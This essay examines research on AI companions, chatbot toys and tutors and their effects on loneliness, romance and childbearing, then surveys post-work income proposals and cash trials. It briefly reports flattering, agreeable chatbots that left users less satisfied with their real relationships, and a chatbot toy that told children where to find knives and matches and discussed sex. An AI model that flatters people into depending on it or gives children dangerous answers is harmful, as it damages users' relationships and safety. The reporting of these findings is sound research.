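The forecast assumes that people with more free time would spend it with each other. Some people already spend free time with AI companions, chatbots they use as friends or romantic partners, and small children can talk to toys with chatbots inside. If machines became better company than most people, a takeoff could give people time for family life but make them want it less.

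### Who uses companions

Estimates of companion use depend heavily on what a survey counts. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. Most users rated their AI companionship as middling, though almost half of Australian users rated it high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

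Figures for younger children are less informative about companionship. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion", a phrase that also covers asking ChatGPT a factual question. Only 15 per cent of these users enjoyed it a lot. When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 66 per cent of the 9- to 12-year-olds named YouTube, and only 4 per cent of all respondents named ChatGPT.

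Adults use AI for company about as often as the young people in Gallup's survey. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4 per cent did so daily, and most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of companion apps. In the US, 27 per cent of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). The center also found that, among 1,000 such users, 31 per cent called the chatbot a friend and another 15 per cent said the relationship was "more complicated".

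Estimates of AI romance differ far more. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* reports a counselling firm's survey in which 28 per cent of Americans said they had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot. But in YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), about four in five of 5,484 American adults ruled it out. Someone who once flirted with a chatbot for an evening might report a relationship in the first survey but still rule one out in the second.

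Romantic use seems to be more common among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15 per cent regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Of these users, 69 per cent wanted to hide how much they used the chatbot, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026).

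Serious AI romance is probably rare, even though many young people have tried a romantic chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to describe their relationship with its chatbots in their own words. Around 40 per cent described a supportive companion, and between 3 and 4 per cent described a romantic or intimate partner.

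### Loneliness and companions

In many surveys, including Gallup's, people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. Lonely people may turn to companions, or companions may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with others. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more for company. The evidence that chatbot use predicts loneliness was weaker. People who increased their use later felt more emotionally isolated on a single-question measure, but chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection.

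Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. The researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use replaced time with people or took up time that users already spent alone.

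Experiments can show how using AI companions affects people, but only for the kind of use they assign. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session over a week, though relief measured straight after a conversation may not last. In a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, some people chatted daily with Replika, a popular companion app, and others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial, which had 183 participants, found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

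UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 first-year students. Each day they texted another student they did not know, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot's messages contained more signs of empathy than the strangers' did, but students offered more support in return when they were texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The result may not hold for isolated old people, who, unlike students, are not surrounded by potential friends.

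*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and also socialised very slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

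Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open AI model to create versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to friendly and relationship-seeking, then assigned 2,028 people to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Friendlier versions made people more attached and keener to seek AI company in future, but did not measurably reduce loneliness, depression or anxiety, or increase social connection. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness.

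### Ordinary chatbots and contact with people

The strongest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who use it mainly for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, with a browser extension blocking more than thirty services. The two-week group saw people in person more often and became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

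Some people hope AI will do their chores and leave them more time for each other. In this trial, the people without AI socialised more and did not work significantly longer. But AI has not yet shortened most people's working day, and it could free far more time if it replaced their jobs.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for keeping to the rules and the others less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group. A correction for the dropouts gave similar results, but it can only adjust for differences the researchers measured.

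AI could also make people less satisfied with the company they have. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week study of chatbots that tend to agree with the user (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). By the end, people were almost as likely to want personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people who could choose between chatbot styles preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood.

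### The argument that companions will reduce births

Some writers expect AI companions to reduce the number of couples and therefore the number of children. Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues this in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* He thinks contraception, television and smartphones each lowered births, partly by giving people something else to do and other lives to imitate. In Brazil, soap operas about small families led viewers to have fewer children. He also notes that the Amish groups that avoid phones completely have the most children. Those groups are also strict in many other ways, so phones may not be the reason.

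Hess quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who predicts that AI will weaken romance in two ways. It could destroy entry-level jobs in law, finance and marketing, lowering young graduates' earnings and status and making them less attractive as partners. AI companions would also offer them affection on demand. The Swedish evidence on robots fits the first prediction, since men who lost work in robot-heavy industries became less likely to marry. The economic pressure might ease once nobody had a career to be judged by, but people would still have AI companions.

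A more detailed version of the argument follows a young man who has trouble finding a girlfriend. He tries an AI girlfriend on his friends' recommendation, falls in love and stops looking for a human partner. About a year later he feels he is missing out and starts dating again, but finds that real women reply slowly and take less interest in him than the chatbot did. By then the AI has a better voice, a realistic face and a longer memory, so he goes back to it. The company has little reason to help him leave, because he pays a monthly subscription. People who find this story plausible have proposed barring companies from signing up anyone under 30 for AI romance unless a therapist recommends it.

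How much this would affect births depends on who uses companions. In a town of 100 men and 100 women where 80 couples have two children each, births would not change if only the 40 single people used companions. If five men who would have married chose a chatbot instead, the town would have up to ten fewer children, a fall of about 6 per cent. The fall would be smaller if some of the women they would have married found husbands who would otherwise have stayed single.

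Current users include both single people and people with partners. Replika has said that 42 per cent of its users are married or in a relationship, and the *Secret Soulmates* survey found regular users among young couples. In the survey, frequent users had less stable relationships and worse communication with their partners. Unhappy partners may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so the survey does not show that chatbots caused these problems. None of these studies followed people for long enough to count marriages or births.

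Companions may mostly comfort people who would be alone anyway. A widower of 85 who talks to a chatbot in the evening doesn't reduce anyone's chance of having children, and the sessions that De Freitas and colleagues studied did ease loneliness for a while. But that relief may make a shy man of 22 less likely to find a partner, because loneliness is part of what pushes people to go out and meet someone. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with few friends who sought emotional support from companions, so the people with the best reason to use them may benefit least.

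ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) describes how AI can also help people find human partners. Mitchell (2026), in *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles*, reports that Match Group, which owns Tinder, asked 1,000 single Americans about AI. Most did not mind someone using it to polish a profile or suggest a date, but a majority regarded companion apps as a warning sign. Match Group makes its money from people who date each other, so it benefits from that finding. If the finding is right, having an AI girlfriend could make it harder to find a human one. In the texting study, pairing students with strangers helped them more than the chatbot did, which suggests that software could simply connect people with each other.

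Early users are a poor guide to how far AI companionship could go. Many tried companions because they were curious or lonely, and they live among people who disapprove of AI romance. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans thought chatbots harmed than helped people who used them for social and mental health support. Disapproval discourages use now but could fade, as it did for online dating. Text and voice models have also improved since the trials by Fang and by Kirk and colleagues, and no trial has tested a companion with a convincing face and years of shared memories. However, the friendliest versions in Kirk's trial lost much of their initial appeal within a month, as the novelty wore off.

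### Toys, tutors and advice for parents

Children will meet AI before they have formed any habits of friendship or romance that it could replace. The first chatbot toys fall far short of Bostrom's perfect parent substitute. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested several and found that Kumma, a talking bear that ran on an OpenAI model, explained where to find knives and matches and discussed sex. Its maker temporarily withdrew it. In a small study published in 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside. The toy coped badly with pretend play and sometimes replied cheerfully to a sad child. Companies could correct much of this with better models, but testing for dangerous answers does not address whether a toddler should learn conversation from a toy that is always available.

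The evidence for AI tutors is stronger. In an after-school programme in Nigeria that the World Bank evaluated, pupils who worked with a chatbot for six weeks, with teachers in the room to guide them, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not. Researchers led by Hamsa Bastani gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey different versions of GPT-4 to practise mathematics. The ordinary version raised their marks on practice problems by 48 per cent, but after the researchers took it away, these pupils did 17 per cent worse in an exam than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* describes a survey of nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the US, Brazil and France. Most said chatbots helped them understand things more deeply, but many, especially in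 the US, felt less creative when using them.

Parents use chatbots too, mostly for advice. Altman has said he relied on ChatGPT constantly in the first weeks after his son was born. In a University of Kansas experiment with 116 parents, most could not tell ChatGPT's text about child health from an expert's, and where they saw a difference they tended to trust ChatGPT more. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31 per cent of companion users had used theirs to think through major family matters, such as whether to have children or where to live. Hess mentions a claim that ChatGPT is talking young women into wanting babies, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would more often confirm what she was already inclined to do.

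These tools could give parents more time with their children or replace some of that time. A chatbot that plans a week's meals in a minute frees a father to play with his daughter. A toy that tells her a bedtime story for twenty minutes every night also frees him, but it replaces about 120 hours a year that he would have spent with her. He might use those hours to play with her at the weekend, or he might watch television. The studies of toys, tutors and advice did not record what parents did with the time they saved.

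In Common Sense Media's survey, older children who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. That is a lot compared with the time most parents spend actively looking after a child that age, but it probably mostly replaced other entertainment, since 9- to 12-year-olds typically spend about five hours a day on screens. For physical care, Hess accepts that no robot can yet replace a babysitter, and changing a nappy is still harder for a machine than many problems in mathematics.

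### Rules for companions

Most governments that regulate AI companions have started with rules on suicide and minors. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's law took effect in January 2026 and adds protections for users the company knows to be under 18, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break and measures against sexual images. People harmed by a violation can sue. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors off many companion chatbots.

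Other proposals go further. A bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. A California senator proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots to children. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions. That month, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits from families whose children had come to harm.

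Age limits would not affect most adults, whose choices matter more for the forecast, but rules on design could. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would forbid companies from designing products to replace social contact, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute, wants the Malaysian government to enforce existing provisions against manipulative design, arguing that the harm falls mainly on heavy users and people with little social support.

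A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company intended to replace its users' friends. Companion rules also leave out most of the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues studied. Their participants mostly wanted help with work and shopping. They had slightly less contact with other people because they no longer needed to ask them for help, and warning labels on romantic chatbots would not change that.

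## Proposals for income after work, and cash trials

The forecast that love and childrearing will replace jobs assumes that people without wages will be well off and will not be at anyone's mercy. Wives who lived on a husband's earnings and Gulf citizens who lived on public salaries were often comfortable but not secure. Most plans for a post-work economy explain how people would get money, but fewer explain why the money would keep coming.

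### Why people might lose their leverage

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that, by default, capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. By capital he means factories, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. At present it is surprisingly hard to buy results with money, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX began two years later with far less money and overtook it. AI would remove this obstacle, because anyone rich enough could run a thousand copies of the best engineer to work on whatever they wanted.

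Most people own little capital and get both their income and their influence from their labour. Laine thinks their labour is also a large part of why governments have treated them well. Since the Industrial Revolution, countries have needed educated workers and prosperous customers to be powerful, and workers could strike if the government ignored them. A state whose economy and army ran on AI would need neither. It might still pay everyone a basic income, but only out of goodwill. Laine also doubts that politics would even out the wealth later, citing *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the big past falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

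He fears a society where nobody can change their position, though he does not expect people to be poor. By his calculation, if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times and they then gave away 1 per cent of it, everyone on Earth could have about $500,000. In his best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, and the only ambition left is to rise among the people one knows. That is very close to the society Collier describes. It would also change the purpose of marriage, because people who could not earn a fortune could still inherit or marry one. Families would have some of the same reasons to supervise a match that they had at Versailles, so romance might become both more important and less free after a takeoff.

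Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, argue that Laine's reasoning may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value much, including disabled people and the old. A rich man who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and this arrangement could outlast paid work. Pensions support their view, because retired people can't strike and politicians still find their pensions very hard to cut. But workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one themselves, and the owners of the machines would have no such expectation. Votes also protect pensioners, and Laine notes that only about 13 per cent of people live in liberal democracies.

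In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander also expects less redistribution than now. He thinks the world might be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, would let the poor live like kings, though he dislikes the idea of a few immortal trillionaires owning most of everything.

How concentrated the wealth becomes depends partly on who can use the technology. In his interview with Patel, Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If free, downloadable models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, he thinks AI could turn out more like electricity.

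The rich might not keep their advantage either. The essay *dos capital* lists assumptions behind forecasts of ever-growing inequality, including that humans keep holding the capital, that they invest sensibly even when AIs are smarter than they are, and that their property rights are respected at any scale. *keeping capital is the challenge* adds that investments hold their value only while investors can get reliable information. One commenter on Laine's essay, *by default capital will matter more than ever*, considers saving money now to spend after AGI a bad strategy. Someone replied that people should mostly prepare for futures that last a long time and that they can influence. Even if the rich did lose their advantage, that alone would not help people who own no capital.

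### Who owns the machines and who can stop the payments

Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people. A universal basic income gives them very little, because the government taxes capital owners and pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the owners only by voting in elections. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays its dividends to residents, while Norway's supports public services. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.

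A negative income tax is a version of basic income that shrinks as people earn. Suppose it pays $12,000 a year to someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 on top, and the payment reaches zero at $24,000 of earnings.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the capital | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income or negative income tax | Taxpayers | Private owners | Any government that changes the law |
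| Public wealth fund | Companies, through dividends | The state | A government that spends the fund on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Companies, through dividends | Each citizen | Companies that fail or stop paying; a government that seizes shares |

Imas thinks depending on a government cheque is dangerous, because people who cannot earn a living would rely on whoever was in power for their basic needs. He sees the same flaw in a negative income tax, but it would protect people from the day it became law. Basic capital comes with property rights, yet it would do little for someone who loses a job six months after the scheme starts. Somebody also has to choose the shares, and Patel gave the example of a portfolio full of Anthropic stock that becomes worthless because an obscure robotics company takes over the market. Trammell is less worried, since private companies make up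 well under 20 per cent of the total value of American firms, excluding the smallest, so a broad fund still captures most of the growth. Imas expects countries to end up with several of these schemes at once.

A government could also hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give some reasons to provide the shares directly. People used to living on wages may save too little, a few owners with armies of autonomous drones could threaten everybody else, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. As an extreme version, they imagine giving each citizen a switch that can shut down a particular piece of machinery. They admit that this sounds cartoonish, but it would restore something like the power to strike, which Laine expects people to lose.

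The choice between these schemes could affect how many children people have. Suppose the state gave every adult $500,000 of shares once, and later generations had to rely on inheritance. A couple with two children could leave each of them $500,000, but a couple with four could leave only $250,000 each, and nobody could earn the difference. Parents who cared about their children's financial position would have a strong reason to stop at two. A scheme that gave shares to every newborn would remove that reason, but it would dilute everyone else's holdings.

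### Taxing an economy without wages

Governments now raise much of their money from taxes on wages, which would disappear along with the jobs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect that as wages shrink, taxes on consumption could replace taxes on labour, because people would still buy things. If AI systems later came to use most of what the economy produced, human consumption would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax capital. They analyse taxes only as a source of revenue, and leave out taxes meant to influence which technologies companies develop.

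Trammell thinks people confuse how a government raises money with how it distributes it. He suggests that a broad tax, for example on consumption, could pay for shares for everyone. He would prefer this to seizing stock from one company that happens to be famous. Patel worried that a yearly wealth tax might start at half a per cent and keep rising, as income tax did, until people stopped investing.

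*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes taxing companies and land. Large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, and every adult would receive a share of the proceeds. Altman guessed that each adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. Imas doubts that land would raise enough. A house is valuable largely because it is close to other people, and that may matter much less in an economy run by machines.

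Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies could pay the government about 3 per cent of the revenue they earn each time someone uses a model. A tax like this, or one on computing, would be easy to understand, but companies could move their data centres to countries without one. A government that owned shares in those companies would still receive dividends if they moved.

A tax could also slow automation. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies automate more than is good even for themselves. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the saved wages but bears only a small part of the harm when that worker stops spending. Suppose a worker earned $50,000 and spent it evenly at fifty companies, including her employer. If her employer dismisses her, it loses $1,000 of sales, and the other forty-nine companies lose $49,000 between them. In the model, a basic income or a tax on capital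 income does not fix the problem because neither changes this calculation. Retraining workers and giving them company shares help somewhat, and a tax on automation fixes it completely.

This result depends on lost wages leading to lost demand. Imas thinks total spending is very unlikely to shrink, because rich owners would have to refuse both to buy anything more and to invest the rest of their money during an AI boom. An automation tax set too high would also delay the wealth that is supposed to pay for everyone's free time.

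### What $1,000 a month would cost

Paying each of the roughly 268 million adults in the United States $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of the roughly $32 trillion economy and more than 60 per cent of what the federal government collected in 2025. If the richer half of adults paid back all they received through higher taxes, the net cost would fall to about $1.6 trillion.

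But $1,000 a month is less than the American poverty line for a person living alone, so it would not let many people stop working. In Jacobs's survey, a slight majority of workers would quit for 80 per cent of their salary or less. Eighty per cent of a typical full-time American salary is about $50,000 a year, and giving that much to every adult would take about 42 per cent of current American GDP.

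Faster growth changes the picture a good deal. The table assumes that the number of adults stays the same and leaves out inflation.

| Growth per year, for ten years | Size of the economy | Share needed to pay $1,000 a month | Monthly payment from a tenth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $39 trillion | 8% | $1,200 |
| 5% | $52 trillion | 6% | $1,600 |
| 10% | $83 trillion | 4% | $2,600 |
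| 20% | $198 trillion | 1.6% | $6,200 |

At 2 per cent growth, about normal for the United States, a basic income stays expensive and small. At 20 per cent, a tenth of the economy would pay each adult about $74,000 a year, enough for a couple to raise children without either working. No large country has ever grown at that pace for a decade. Laine argues that the share of output governments could collect might also fall as the owners of the machines gained power.

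A family could find that $74,000 bought less than it expected, because homes in popular places and the time of human nurses, nannies and teachers would stay scarce. After ten years of 20 per cent growth, a payment fixed at $1,000 would be about a sixth the size of one that had grown with the economy.

### If the jobs go before the wealth arrives

A basic income large enough to live on becomes affordable only after substantial growth, and people could lose their jobs before then. Molly Kinder, a researcher at Brookings, has called this the "messy middle". Patel described a version in which AI replaces many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Suppose a software engineer costs a company $200,000 a year. If the AI that replaces him costs $190,000, society is only $10,000 richer, which is too little to replace his salary, whereas an AI that costs $10,000 would leave $190,000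 to share.

Trammell thinks the bad scenario would require a narrow range of conditions, in which AI is good enough to do the job but barely cheaper than the person. He also expects that once machines can do so much, prices will fall quickly or interest rates will be very high, so even small savings would go a long way. That would help only people with savings. He thinks the dangerous range is wider for poor countries, because they start with less and own little of the AI industry, and that they should invest in it soon.

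Sharing the gains would be hard even if they were large enough. No government knows exactly which workers lost their jobs to AI. Patel doubted that voters would accept paying a dismissed engineer $200,000 a year while many people with jobs earned far less.

Imas fears a slow decline more than a sudden one. American telephone companies replaced their operators with machines from about 1920 to 1940, and many of the women ended up in jobs that paid less, but nobody declared an emergency. He expects that a quick rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would get a fast response, as the pandemic did, whereas a gradual fall in pay might get none.

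A messy transition would be bad for families even if it ended well. In Sweden, men who had lost work in industries with many robots were less likely to marry and to have a first child. A couple who waited ten years for the payments to become generous before having children might by then be too old.

### What companies and governments had proposed by late 2026

AI companies were making detailed proposals by 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which it published in June, recommends measures for three levels of American unemployment:

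- At about 5 per cent: wage insurance, training grants, and wider access to investment accounts, which could also hold stakes in AI companies.
- At about 10 per cent: larger unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, and incentives for companies to replace workers gradually.
- At unprecedented levels: new taxes to pay for basic income, public wealth funds or shares for citizens.

The company says it is least sure about the last of these, the only one that resembles a post-work society. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that Amodei suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes an earlier list of ideas, from an Anthropic meeting in Washington, that included a sovereign wealth fund and new value-added taxes for the fastest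 scenarios.

Other company leaders disagree about the form of the payment. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" and sees no need to save. Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough by themselves. He now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for every citizen. Computing power would be a risky income, because recipients would have to use it well or find a buyer, and its price has usually fallen quickly.

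Economists at Google DeepMind have compared the options. Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* by their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, how well they would last in different futures, and how feasible they are. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title used a team of AI agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends starting with a negative income tax and adding industrial policy for particular sectors, because this would do little harm if the disruption turned out to be mild.

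In October 2026 Anthropic set out a plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund. Under *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that the company's value rose above a baseline. Stockholders must still approve the plan. The fund might give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic would own the fund outright, and had not said who would oversee it or benefit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). People who relied on the fund would therefore be relying on the company. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, 5 per cent would be $100 billion. That is about $370 for each American adult, or $15 a year if the fund earned 4 per cent and paid it out.

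Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. It would give the public half of the major AI companies, in a fund worth $7 trillion. At a 4 per cent return, the fund could pay each adult about $87 a month. Paying $1,000 a month would take about $80 trillion, so the companies would have to grow more than tenfold before public ownership of half the industry could support people without jobs. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries that usually supply such funds, like oil in Norway and Alaska. President Trump has also talked about AI companies "giving back" to the public, but has not offered a plan on the scale of Sanders's.

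The companies had their own reasons for making these offers. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) note in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that the offers came shortly before both companies planned to sell shares on the stock market. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly, which should worry anyone who hopes the state will protect children from manipulative AI companions.

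The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital in law. A 2025 act gives every citizen born between 2025 and 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in it. If the money grows at 5 per cent a year above inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 in today's dollars when the child turns eighteen.

### What people did with the money

Altman helped to pay for the best-known American trial of a basic income, in which Krause and colleagues found no rise in births. The research group OpenResearch ran it in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. People who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week (about eight working days a year) less than those who got $50, and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison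 group, which is an eighth of what they were paid.

Most of the extra time went to leisure, with smaller increases in travel and in managing money. Parents supervised their children more closely, but the children's school results hardly changed. Participants felt less stressed in the first year, but this effect had disappeared by the second. So the money gave these families slightly more time, and there is little sign that they reorganised their lives around each other.

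The German trial gave even less reason to expect people to stop working. From 2021 to 2024 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month, and the economic institute DIW Berlin compared them with about 1,600 others. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when the trial began and had middle incomes. Both groups went on working about 40 hours a week. Those who received the payment changed jobs more often and became more satisfied with their work and their lives. They also saved a large part of the money, slept more and spent more time with other people.

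They all lived alone when the trial began, so they are the kind of people who would have to form couples for the forecast to come true. But 122 people are too few to show whether the payment led more of them to find partners or have children. If 15 per cent would normally have had a child within three years, that would be about 18 people, and chance alone could easily make it 14 or 22. The payment would have had to raise births by more than 40 per cent for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

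The American trials of negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982 are a reason for caution about evidence on couples. Husbands reduced their work by about two weeks a year and wives by about three. Early results from Seattle and Denver suggested that the payments broke up marriages, which helped turn politicians against the idea. A reanalysis in 1990 concluded that the payments had not had this effect.

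In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep even if they found a job. They worked about six days more over a year than other unemployed people and reported better wellbeing. Since 2022, Ireland has paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen by lottery. They spent several more hours a week on their art than artists who were not chosen, and the government has decided to continue the scheme. Artists already had something they wanted to do with their time, so they are a poor guide to what other people would do.

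### Why a trial cannot show a world without work

All of these payments were temporary except in Ireland, where artists may hope for further payments, and people do not give up a career for three years of payments. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, $12,000 a year for fifty years is worth about $258,000 today, more than seven times what participants in the OpenResearch trial received. Even so, $12,000 a year is less than a typical wage.

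Like the unemployed and the lottery winners, the people in the trials lived among people with jobs, so trials that pay scattered individuals probably understate how much less people would work and how much more they would see each other.

Payments to whole communities come closer to a post-work income. Alaska's yearly dividend goes to nearly every resident and has no end date. It has had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points, perhaps because some people cut their hours while shops hired more staff because customers had more to spend. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for twelve years. Two years in, people were working as much as before, though some had left paid jobs to run their own businesses. Both payments are too small to live on comfortably, and both economies still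 needed workers.

No trial has taken away people's jobs and given them a good income for life, and it would be hard to justify one that did. Researchers could still pay whole towns enough to live on for a decade or more, and record marriages, births and the hours parents spend with their children. Anthropic's $200 million research fund is large enough for a modest version. Paying 1,000 adults $2,000 a month for eight years would cost $192 million, not including the researchers' pay.

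## Proposals for time, care and social roles after work

Even a generous basic income would not give people a sense of purpose, company during the day or the respect of their neighbours. Some proposals are meant to provide these things directly, through guaranteed jobs, shorter working weeks, pay for parents, different schools or more clubs. Researchers have tested several of these proposals, though rarely with AI in mind.

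### Guaranteed jobs and civic service

Under a job guarantee, the state offers paid work to anyone who wants it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, prefer this to a basic income, which they think would provide financial security but risk a "meaning vacuum". They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members want rich countries to aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher output. In their plan, the gains from AI would fund jobs that markets undervalue, such as teaching, mental health support and restoring damaged land, while machines did the dangerous and monotonous work.

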